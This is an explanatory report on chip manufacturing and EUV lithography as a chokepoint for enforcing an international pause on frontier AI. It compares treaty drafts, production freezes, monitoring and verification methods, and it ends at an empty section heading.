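# Chip fabrication and lithography as a chokepoint for a global AI pause

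## How AI chips are made and what stopping production would mean

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The best-known examples are the data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. Developers of the most capable models link thousands of these chips into one machine. Several steps in the chips' supply chain have only one, two or three important suppliers, so some researchers and campaigners have proposed using chip production as a chokepoint. If governments agreed to pause work on the most capable general-purpose systems ("frontier" AI), they could enforce the pause by stopping or monitoring the factories.

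### From design to server

Nvidia designs its chips and pays others to make them. ASML's *How microchips are made* calls companies like Nvidia "fabless" and contrasts them with foundries, which manufacture chips under contract. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Its factories, like all those that make chips on silicon wafers, are called fabs. Nvidia's annual filing for fiscal 2026 names TSMC and Samsung as the foundries that produce its wafers.

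A wafer is a thin disc of very pure silicon. *Building the Pause Button*, a list of suppliers by the campaign group PauseAI, gives Shin-Etsu, Sumco and Siltronic as the main makers. The fab builds the circuit on the wafer layer by layer. In the deposition step, either gases react on the wafer's surface to form a solid film or vaporised metal condenses there (*How are microchips made?*, by the Belgian research institute imec). Technicians coat the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical that comes mostly from Japanese companies such as JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo.

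Next, a lithography machine shines light through a mask that carries the pattern of one layer, and its optics shrink the image onto the wafer. The machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy, as ASML's *Lithography principles* describes. Etching removes material where the resist leaves it exposed, and bombarding chosen areas with ions changes how well they conduct electricity. The fab repeats this cycle many times before the circuit is complete.

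Two kinds of lithography machine matter for AI chips. Immersion DUV machines shine deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm) through a film of water onto the wafer. EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nm, and the shorter wavelength lets them print finer lines. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and each costs more than $150 million, according to Evertiq's *Zooming in on the machine that prints microchips* (2025). A fab without EUV can still get finer features from DUV by printing one layer in several exposures, a technique called multiple patterning, but this adds steps and chances of error.

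Each generation of fabrication process is called a node and is named in nanometres, such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 3 nm. The number once gave the size of the smallest feature on the chip. It no longer measures anything on the chip, though a smaller number still means a more advanced process. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. It matters a good deal for AI accelerators because they are large, so a wafer holds fewer of them and a single flaw can ruin more silicon. A fab that can make an advanced chip may still produce few usable ones if its yield is poor.

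After the last layer is done, a laser cuts the wafer into separate chips, which are then inspected and mounted, according to the German laser maker TRUMPF. An AI accelerator also needs fast memory, because its processor can calculate far faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. Manufacturers therefore place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips, beside the processor. Nvidia buys its memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory on one base, and Nvidia uses TSMC's CoWoS technology for this step. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet do further assembly and testing, and the product ships to a data centre as part of a server.

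A pause could therefore target several stages of production, and it would take effect faster at some than at others. An order to TSMC to stop making AI processors would cut output at once, though wafers in progress and finished parts in storage would remain. An order to ASML to stop selling EUV machines would leave installed machines running and would mainly limit how much capacity the industry could add later. Processors need memory and packaging before they can go into servers, so a halt at either stage would leave already fabricated processors unusable.

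### Training, inference and the units of computing

AI developers use accelerators for training and inference. Training produces a model by processing a very large body of data and adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that running one copy of a trained model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, while training and deploying an advanced model takes tens of thousands. Inference still takes up much of the world's computing, because companies run many copies to serve many users.

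Engineers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, in FLOP (floating-point operations). They often compare chips in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 accelerator. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define this unit as 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute is a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities.

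Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One H100 working at half its rated speed performs about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so it would take about 256 years to do that training. A thousand H100s would take about three months if the work divided evenly. Anyone who wants to train a model of that size in a useful time must therefore obtain chips in bulk.

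The H100-equivalent is a rough unit because it measures arithmetic speed but not memory or the links between chips, which also affect how well a cluster trains models. Scher and colleagues accept this limitation because they consider speed the most important factor. A count in H100-equivalents will probably overstate the training value of chips with unusually little memory or slow connections.

### Why computing is easier to control than data or ideas

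Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, computing power and people who know how to combine them. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is the best of these for governments to act on, citing four properties.

Large installations are detectable. Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which by the paper's arithmetic would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a load of that size needs a substantial building and a power connection. Chips are also excludable, because whoever holds the hardware can unplug it or refuse access, and two users cannot both use a chip's full output at once. They are quantifiable, since inspectors can count them and look up their speed. Fourth, their supply chain is concentrated.

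Data and algorithms are harder to control than chips, mainly because people can copy them at almost no cost. Once a researcher has published a method, nobody can withdraw it. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Trained models are hard to control for a similar reason, since a thief who copies the parameters has the whole model.

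The price of AI chips also limits who can buy them. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025 (roughly $31,000 each), which is too much for most hobbyists but very little for a state. According to PauseAI, OpenAI trained GPT-4, its 2023 model, on 25,000 Nvidia A100s at $10,000 each, or $250 million for the processors alone.

The argument is strongest for chips in large, declared clusters and weakens once chips go missing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of how governments could check each other's compliance, compares AI chips with nuclear materials but notes that the chips look like other computers from a distance and have no notable physical signature. A state could also hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden that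 way. These difficulties are a large part of the case for acting at the factory, where the chips are still in a few known places.

### Freezing, monitoring or restricting production

Governments could do three different things at the fab, and the differences matter more than the shared label of "chip controls" suggests.

A production freeze halts the manufacture of new AI accelerators but leaves existing ones in place. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) propose one, which they call a chip production moratorium. They argue that the cost, size and fragility of chip factories make it feasible, and that rival states could easily verify it for themselves. The claim about verification holds best for a fab that has shut down completely, because satellite images and electricity use would reveal a restart. But fabs that make AI processors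 may also make chips for phones. A government that wants to keep phone chips in production has to stop some designs and allow others, and someone must then check what is on the wafers. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdles to the verified shutdown of a fab, but they expect inspecting working fabs to take significant effort. It is therefore hard to see how a freeze could be easy to verify without disrupting the rest of the electronics industry.

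Under monitored production, factories keep making AI chips, and inspectors track every chip from the fab to a declared data centre. Scher and colleagues prefer this arrangement to a complete ban, which they keep in reserve in case smuggling proves impossible to prevent. Their tracking would cover processors, memory, packaging and assembly, and production would stop wherever it was not in place. Hospitals, businesses and other users could still get chips to run existing models. However, every monitored chip adds to the hardware that a government could seize if it left the agreement. This could shorten breakout time, meaning how long a party that abandons the agreement needs to build what it forbids, so the draft would also allow annual limits on output.

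The remaining option is to permit only chips built for inference, which run existing models well but are impractical for training new ones. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, whereas a few dozen can run a finished model, so designers could hinder training far more than inference by restricting the connections between chips. Barnett and colleagues judge that such hardware still needs significant work.

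Hardware limits that only make training impractical may not stop a government. A company avoids a wasteful way of training because it costs too much, but a government with billions to spend might accept the waste. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns against confusing what companies choose with what states can do. Any ban on training hardware also becomes less effective as more of a system's ability comes from inference. Since OpenAI's o-series, developers have obtained better results by letting a model compute for longer while it answers.

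### New chips and installed chips

All three measures act on the flow of new chips. None of them removes a chip from the stock that data centres already hold.

Production of new chips is much easier to govern than the stock of existing ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* counts fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, whereas millions of chips already exist and there is no central record of where they are. Locating them would take sales records, inspections, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and even then some uncertainty would remain.

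Existing chips would still matter if production stopped. Production now grows so fast that old chips soon become a small share of the total, but Scher and colleagues rightly argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of chips outside supervision. Ten thousand hidden accelerators can train the same model whether the rest of the world owns one million or one hundred million. In a freeze, no new chips would arrive, so the existing stock would be all there is, and it would shrink only as hardware wore out. AI chips typically serve for a few years, but owners retire many of them because better ones are available, and in a freeze they would have good reason to keep old machines running.

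The importance of existing chips also depends on when the freeze begins. Barnett and colleagues suggest that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even without controls on existing chips, assuming nobody has yet built enough hardware to create it. They also cite forecasts from 2025 that the world's AI computing capacity would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. If those forecasts are about right, starting the freeze two years late would leave about ten times as much computing capacity in place, and the assumption becomes harder to defend as the delay grows. Scher and colleagues, writing later in 2025 from the same institute, made the search for existing chips a central part of their proposed treaty.

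Whether a halt in chip production could enforce a pause then depends on several things that can be at least partly measured. The first is whether production can be stopped at all, which depends on how few companies control each step and whether inspectors can tell an AI processor from other chips on the same production line. Somebody may also get around the halt, most plausibly China, which has its own foundries and chip designers and is trying to build its own lithography machines. The record of US export controls is relevant here, but those controls deny chips to one rival while the countries that impose them carry on, whereas a global freeze would bind the leaders too and would need their consent. Smuggling and undeclared stocks could also undermine a halt. Finally, it matters how long a halt would remain effective, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models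 with fewer operations, and each improvement makes existing chips more useful.

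## Treaty drafts and design studies for halting chip production

Proposals to hold back a technology by regulating chip factories are older than today's AI. Much of Gwern Branwen's *Slowing Moore's Law* was written when a supercomputer capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second was still a forecast for 2019. Moore's law is the long-running trend towards cheaper and more powerful chips. Branwen asks whether governments could interrupt it at the factories to delay brain emulation, the simulation of a whole human brain on a computer.

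According to the essay, fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing. About 20 manufacturers could produce at the old 130 nm node but only five at 22 or 20 nm, as factories became more expensive. A fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, and by 2015 TSMC was planning one for more than $26 billion. Regulation might push chipmakers into smaller, scattered plants. Branwen replies that small plants would make expensive chips, so the industry could disperse only by slowing down, which is what the regulator wanted. This argument works for chips sold to consumers, but less well for a government that wants a limited number of AI processors and is willing to pay a high price for them.

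Branwen allowed that slower chips might not delay every kind of AI. AI built from scratch might need far less hardware than an emulated brain if someone found efficient algorithms, and a hardware slowdown would then make it more likely that such AI arrived before brain emulation. The link between chips and AI is much clearer now. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by an advisory board, the computing used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for the past decade.

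### The Chip Production Moratorium

In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues compared five plans for halting dangerous AI in a short workshop paper. Two paragraphs set out their Chip Production Moratorium, which would freeze production worldwide.

The moratorium is attractive because inspectors would need to confirm only that certain factories are not making certain chips. Rival states could check this without trusting each other's reports. Most proposed agreements instead require inspectors to find out what a chip is computing, and in particular whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

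Barnett and colleagues treat controls on existing chips and on algorithmic research as helpful but perhaps unnecessary. They assume that nobody yet has enough hardware for dangerous AI, and they expect near-term progress to depend on getting more. Their paper also describes a plan called Last-minute Wake-up, in which governments act only after serious harm. Those governments then have to monitor chips in data centres, perhaps switch many of them off, ban some research and limit the release of the most capable models. A government that waits therefore loses the moratorium's main advantage.

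Barnett and colleagues are less clear about which chip production would stop. They refer in one sentence to new AI hardware and in another to new cutting-edge chips, which would include the processors in recent phones and laptops. They also suggest that one state might impose the moratorium alone as a last resort, and that this possibility might persuade rivals to negotiate. They do not explain how. The United States could press suppliers in allied countries to stop, but Chinese fabs would presumably keep running unless somebody sabotaged or attacked them.

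### Article VI of the draft treaty

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is much more detailed. It creates an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body that coordinates inspections. Article VI covers chip production.

Tracking begins when a fab makes the processor or the high-bandwidth memory and lasts until the chip is in a declared data centre. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in such a facility, so even a small leak of chips from a factory would matter. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a total that 16 H100s could reach in about two years, according to its calculations.

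A plant without tracking must stop production until the technical body approves its tracking. The Council may also cap the world's annual output of AI chips at a level that replaces ageing hardware and allows modest growth.

The voting rules make the halt stronger than the cap. Each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so either the United States or China could keep an unmonitored plant closed by blocking the declaration that would reopen it. A cap appears to need every member's consent. If the two countries disagree, unmonitored plants would probably stay shut under the draft while monitored ones could expand.

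Article VI is stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips. Members may normally sell AI chips to each other, and the technical body tracks each sale. A sale of chipmaking machines requires consensus in the Council, which must consider whether the buyer might divert the machines or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues justify the difference on the grounds that an AI chip is typically useful for a few years, whereas a fab can produce chips for many. Without the stricter rule, a country could join the treaty, buy the machines, build its own supply chain and then withdraw. Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor machines, and members would need permission to sell them even advanced non-AI chips.

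The draft leaves several important details to an unwritten annex, including what counts as an AI chip, which factories count as producers, and how inspectors would monitor those factories. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise current AI chips easily by their large memory and matrix-multiplying circuits, but the treaty would also have to cover future designs.

### Why the draft prefers monitoring to a ban

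Scher and colleagues considered a complete ban on new AI chips and saw one clear advantage in it, a longer breakout time. If governments had decommissioned the chips and their supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give others time to notice and intervene.

They still prefer monitoring, mainly because a ban would lose the chips' value in permitted uses. A ban would also need inspectors, to confirm that closed fabs stay closed and that converted ones make no AI chips. Monitoring also gives countries a reason to join, because members may make and own AI chips without provoking a response from other states. They compare this to nuclear safeguards, under which states without nuclear weapons may have civilian reactors if they accept inspection.

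This choice depends heavily on how well governments can monitor chips in use. The draft assumes that inspectors will at first need continuing physical access to data centres, because secure monitoring devices on the chips themselves may take another two to five years to develop. If inspectors cannot establish what a chip is doing, the draft requires its owner to switch it off. That would stop a violation in progress but do little to lengthen breakout time, since the owner could switch the chip back on after leaving the treaty. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that good verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. They offer no way to test this, and there may be none until such a treaty exists.

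The date of an agreement also affects breakout time. *AI breakout time*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, points out that existing models help researchers develop the next ones. If so, the last fifth of the way to a dangerous system will take less time than the fifth before it. If a pause begins when models are more capable, a violator has less development left to do and better models to help with it.

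### Checking what a factory makes

Fabs are hard to hide. Branwen's essay describes an Intel plant with 400,000 square feet of cleanrooms and reports electricity use of 55 to 65 megawatts in one case. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider satellites reliable for finding AI data centres above about 10 megawatts, so satellites should easily find a large fab too. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to watching for new fab construction.

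Satellites and power records can show that a fab has shut down, but not what a working fab makes. Koopmanschap and Barten list fabs among the industrial sites that investigators could mistake for data centres because both use electricity steadily. A partial halt therefore needs inspectors inside the plant to check, for example, that it makes only authorised designs or no more than a set number of chips.

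An alternative is to require new chips to have built-in mechanisms that limit or report their use, and to have inspectors confirm that each batch has them. Barnett and colleagues put this in their lowest category of readiness, which covers measures that lack a working prototype.

Scher and colleagues look to arms control for precedents, such as the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. It allowed thirteen years of inspections at sites that had made the banned missiles. Inspectors could watch the perimeter continuously and weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile, but they could not enter the vehicles or the sites. This arrangement relied on missiles being large. Monitoring a fab's perimeter in the same way would accomplish much less, because a small van can carry many AI chips and, as Scher and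 colleagues accept, a chip's appearance reveals little about what it can do.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers a closer parallel because it follows nuclear material through many kinds of plant. It monitors more than 700 declared facilities, with over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and more than 23,000 seals. It also advises on the design of new plants to make inspections easier and cheaper. Chip inspectors could use the same methods to track processors between the fab, the packaging plant and the server factory. They would still need another way to identify what was on each wafer, because a seal on a container does not reveal its contents.

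The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for closing factories altogether. Its members have declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. But those plants made weapons that their owners had agreed to give up, while an AI chip fab makes one of the world's most profitable products.

Governments also station inspectors in commercial plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without federal inspectors present. But these inspectors work for the company's own government. A fab under an AI treaty might have to let officials from a rival country work close to manufacturing secrets that their government wants.

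### The hardwired pause

Scher and colleagues would leave training hardware in place and monitor it, while a newer proposal would gradually replace it. According to the science magazine Nautilus, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on this "hardwired pause" in early October 2026. Three of them, the Berkeley professors Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarised the plan in an op-ed published in Spanish as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* and in English in the Indian newspaper Mint.

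The proposed pause begins with a halt to the production of chips that can train frontier models, such as Nvidia's current accelerators. Factories switch to making inference-only chips. Existing chips stay in use for serving users until there are enough inference-only chips, and then their owners retire them. In the meantime, governments must register the great majority of existing chips and check that nobody is using them for training. Some training-capable chips might remain in "scientific preserves", where researchers could use them openly under international supervision.

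Some inference-only chips would have a single approved model built permanently into their circuits. The Toronto company Taalas has made such a chip for a small Llama model from Meta, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. The Berkeley authors note that these chips have limited commercial appeal while new models quickly replace old ones. A pause that required them would also improve the business case for making them, because the same models would stay in use for years.

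The hardwired pause differs from the draft treaty mainly in retiring old chips. A government that left the hardwired pause in its later years would first have to restart production of training chips or find some that the census had missed. Under the draft treaty, it would already have them in its data centres. The hardwired pause should therefore lengthen breakout time, but it requires replacing an enormous stock of hardware. It gives little of this protection at first, when the old chips are all still in service and the tools for checking them are least mature.

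Eichengreen and colleagues claim that the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Their main argument is that cheating would have to happen on a large scale. Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship. To go well beyond Astra, a violator would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, while persuading the world that it was doing something else. Fithian adds that AI chips leave a long paper trail, because companies that buy expensive equipment report it to reduce their taxes.

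This argument is convincing for a new frontier model trained from scratch with today's methods, but it applies less to smaller violations. Scher and colleagues would also prohibit further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of their limit for new ones. On their assumptions, 16 H100s could reach that limit in about ten weeks. Tax records might still reveal those chips, but the operation would be far easier to conceal than a rival to Astra. Tax records are also more useful against companies than against a government that wants to hide its own purchases.

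The Berkeley paper uses game theory to address fears of cheating. The United States and China would be in a repeated game, in which a state that cheats today loses the benefits of cooperation later. With adequate monitoring, that loss can outweigh the immediate gain. This reasoning works if the game continues after a state cheats. A government that expected superintelligence to give it a permanent advantage might think that one successful violation would end the game, and the threat of losing future cooperation would then deter it much less.

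Mint lists several weaknesses in its plan. American and Chinese leaders may lack the patience for a long agreement, and they may not sustain one without a thorough count of existing chips. Governments would have to monitor chip production strictly. The companies that own today's best models could also become protected monopolies unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. The plan assumes that both countries want to pause if each can confirm that the other has paused. Fithian acknowledges that the verification tools still need work.

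### Where enforcement would fail first

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compare eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. They include the draft treaty but not the Chip Production Moratorium or the hardwired pause, which came later. They divide enforcement into keeping declared data centres within the rules, getting every new chip into a declared data centre, and finding undeclared chips. They then ask how small a violation can become before each kind of enforcement stops working.

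Most of the eight proposals focus on declared data centres. Six would track chip production, but only three include fab inspections. Export controls on fab equipment and caps on chip production each appear in two.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips will fail first. They argue that better training methods steadily reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model, so a violator needs fewer chips, and a data centre with fewer chips is easier to hide. The table shows how the visible signs disappear.

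| Size of cluster | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers beside a building of about 2,000 m² | Rarely on small buildings: 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices |
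| 100 H100-equivalents | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Electricity records become less useful in the same way. Even a steady 10-megawatt load could belong to a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. A 100-kilowatt load is typical of mid-size commercial customers, of which there are millions.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes mainly from one program that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. But the figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although they consider the larger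 size difficult to conceal.

Fab controls should remain effective for longer than efforts to find secret data centres. Today nobody could secretly build a fab for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. As training becomes more efficient, older and simpler chips may be enough for a violation, and a secret fab becomes more plausible. But that fab would still be larger than the data centre its chips would go into, so inspectors would lose the ability to find the data centre before they lost the ability to find the fab. This is a strong reason to control chips at the factory. If every new chip goes straight into a monitored facility, governments need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. That search may still fail, and production controls cannot correct the failure afterwards.

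This conclusion rests partly on Koopmanschap and Barten's assumption that the treaty's system of production controls is technically sufficient. They examine how the system would handle smaller violations, but do not test whether inspectors could run it in a working fab. They also consider only AI accelerators, leaving out gaming GPUs and ordinary processors, which could become more important as training methods improve.

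### Calls for a complete hardware halt

Some writers want to go further than monitored production. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a 2026 LessWrong post, begins with models whose parameters are public. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safety training at negligible cost, and the post identifies no promising way to prevent this. Keeping parameters secret offers limited protection, because thieves may still steal them. The post cites a RAND analysis which found that no AI laboratory was close to the level of security needed against the most capable states. The post concludes that hardware is the only physical chokepoint left.

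The premises are reasonable but only partly support a production halt. Leaked models run on chips that already exist, and one copy of a model may need no more than a few dozen of them. A halt would limit how many copies people could run and slow the training of successors, but it would not remove a dangerous model already in circulation. Barnett and colleagues recognise this problem and say that governments must concentrate on inference once such a system exists. Someone whose main fear is leaked models has more reason to want control over existing chips than over new ones.

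Dismantling the supply chain would be more drastic still. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate it. Rebuilding after a shutdown might be quicker than building it the first time, because engineers would remember how the processes worked. Branwen thought this knowledge would be of little use without the factories, since people would be making chips in tiny, expensive batches. Neither estimate has much evidence behind it, because no country has dismantled an advanced chip industry and then tried to rebuild it. Scher and colleagues raise the most practical objection to dismantling, which is that the extra breakout time may not be worth the loss of every future AI chip.

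The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* makes a broader objection, that treaties do not stop countries from acquiring powerful technology. Five countries were recognised nuclear powers when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and four more have since acquired the bomb. In this account, American security guarantees did more than the treaty to persuade allies not to build weapons. The objection has force against any plan that relies on signatures, but less against one that relies on ASML and TSMC, because a country that defied a chip treaty would still need machines it could not buy. The point about guarantees still matters, because a government may refuse to give up AI chips unless it believes that somebody will protect it from those who keep them.

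### Legal, commercial and political obstacles

Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, though they warn that these may stop enforcement before any technical limit does. They also do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement or what would happen after someone discovered a violation. A design study can show that a measure is technically possible, but not that governments would adopt it or keep to it.

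Sovereignty is the most awkward of these problems because TSMC is in Taiwan, which China claims and most states do not recognise. Scher and colleagues propose copying a nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar agreement could bring inspectors into TSMC's fabs. But Taiwan would have to put its most valuable industry under a Council on which China has a veto and Taiwan has no seat. The Netherlands, home of ASML, would not be a founding member either, although the draft allows states with particular influence over AI to be added.

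Governments would also have to bind private companies. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States has done this before, for example by amending the Clean Air Act after it ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. If the US government took control of privately owned chips, the Constitution would require it to compensate the owners.

Commercial resistance would probably be considerable. In September 2026, after the head of the AI company Anthropic called for slower development, Nvidia's shares fell 3%, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6% in a day (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, Los Angeles Times, 2026), although nobody in that debate had proposed closing a factory. Analysts told the newspaper that a pause in training would do little harm to AI companies' growth, because they could keep selling access to existing models. Chipmakers would have no similar source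 of revenue in a production freeze, although the hardwired pause would still let them make inference chips.

Political support is missing for now. The Los Angeles Times reported that President Trump dismissed the risks and said the United States must stay ahead of China. Scher and colleagues admit that the will for their treaty does not exist, and propose building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses doubt about international restraint but argues that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. Holliday told Nautilus that willingness may be the hardest part of the hardwired pause, but that it could shift within months if AI-enabled cyberattacks began to cripple critical infrastructure.

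## The engineering behind ASML's EUV monopoly

The draft treaty's strict rules on selling chipmaking machines would achieve little if a country could leave the agreement and buy the same machines elsewhere. But ASML is still the only manufacturer of EUV lithography machines, as its *Strategic report* for 2025 confirms. Its monopoly rests on decades of work with a kind of light that almost every material absorbs.

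### Why advanced chips need this light

Engineers estimate the smallest feature that a lithography machine can print with the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how well the optics gather and focus light, and k₁ covers the rest of the optical and chemical process. An immersion DUV machine uses 193 nm light and has an aperture of 1.35 and a k₁ of about 0.27, which gives a limit of just under 39 nm. For a single exposure, k₁ cannot fall below 0.25, so immersion machines have almost no room left to improve. A standard EUV machine uses 13.5 nm light and reaches 13 nm despite its smaller aperture of 0.33.

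Multiple patterning lets DUV machines print features smaller than their resolution limit, but an official of the Korean chip industry association told The Korea Herald that EUV is effectively indispensable below the 7 nm node. The next generation of EUV also comes from ASML, whose "High-NA" machines raise the aperture to 0.55 and lower the resolution limit to about 8 nm. Intel already uses them for some layers of a laptop processor, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026).

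### From tin droplet to wafer

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors where older machines use lenses. Because ordinary atoms do not emit light at this wavelength, the machine must also make the light from plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost some of their electrons.

The process begins with a generator that shoots about 50,000 tiny droplets of molten tin across a chamber every second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger one turns it into plasma. The tin ions give off light in every direction at wavelengths around 13.5 nm.

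A large curved mirror, the collector, gathers this light and focuses it into the rest of the machine. The collector faces the exploding tin directly. Hydrogen in the chamber slows the debris and reacts with tin on the mirror to form a gas, which removes much of the deposit but not all of it.

Four more mirrors shape the beam and direct it at the mask, which is also a mirror, with a pattern of light-absorbing material on top. Another six mirrors shrink the reflected pattern to a quarter of its size and project it onto the wafer as a narrow strip of light. The wafer stage moves the wafer under this strip while the mask moves in step with it, four times as fast. When the machine has printed one area of up to 26 by 33 millimetres, the stage moves the wafer into position for the next.

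Each EUV mirror absorbs around 30% of the light that hits it. The mirrors consist of about 50 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, and even a perfect one would reflect only about 75%. After the collector, the light reflects off four shaping mirrors, the mask and six projection mirrors. About 2% of it (0.7¹¹) survives these eleven reflections.

A source that feeds 250 watts of EUV light into these optics therefore delivers about 5 watts to the wafer. A typical dose is 40 millijoules per square centimetre, and a 300-millimetre wafer has an area of 707 square centimetres, so exposing one layer takes about 28 joules. Five watts provide that in just under six seconds. A 10-watt source would need almost two and a half minutes, so even if moving wafers took no time, the machine could print no more than 25 an hour, compared with 220 for ASML's NXE:3800E.

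Because light is lost at every mirror, small differences in mirror quality matter. If each surface reflected 65% of the light instead of 70%, less than 1% would reach the wafer, and the machine would need a source more than twice as powerful to keep its speed. These losses make EUV machines use a lot of electricity. In measurements from 2020, one EUV machine drew 1.3 megawatts, ten times as much as an immersion machine.

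### Cymer, Trumpf and Zeiss

ASML designs and assembles the machine, but other firms developed its most difficult parts. Cymer, in San Diego, makes the light source. ASML bought the company in 2013, when weak sources were the main obstacle to using EUV in production. A rival source would have to hit tens of thousands of droplets a second for weeks on end, protect the collector and keep the dose steady. A dose error of more than 2% is reason to stop the machine. The Japanese company Gigaphoton developed a similar source, so Cymer is not the only company that understands the physics, but ASML's production machines use Cymer's.

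The laser that vaporises the tin comes from Trumpf, a family-owned German company. This carbon dioxide laser has an average power of tens of kilowatts, which it must deliver in precisely timed pulses around the clock. Industrial lasers for cutting steel reach similar power but don't need such precise timing.

Carl Zeiss SMT, also German, makes the mirrors. Its engineers measure each surface for imperfections and remove them with a beam of ions, in places molecule by molecule. According to PauseAI, probably no other company could make these optics. ASML owns 24.9% of Carl Zeiss SMT, the Zeiss group's semiconductor subsidiary, and the foundation-owned parent company holds the rest. PauseAI describes the stake as 25% of Zeiss, bought in 2016.

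The Zeiss mirrors are probably the hardest of these parts to replace. A more powerful laser can compensate for a poor source, and a more powerful source can compensate for mirrors that reflect too little light, but nothing compensates for a mirror that blurs the image. A newcomer would also have to make all the parts work together. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told The Korea Herald that controlling particles and hydrogen inside it takes decades of know-how.

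This division of labour means that three governments could each stop production of new machines. The Netherlands could shut down ASML's assembly lines, Germany could cut off the supply of mirrors and lasers, and the United States could cut off the light sources. China also has some influence, because ASML's machines contain magnets made with rare earth elements. China restricted exports of these elements in 2025, then suspended the restrictions for a year under a trade agreement. ASML reports that the restrictions had no material effect on its customers. If all these countries supported a pause, a change of policy by one government would not be enough to restart production.

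### How Nikon and Canon fell behind

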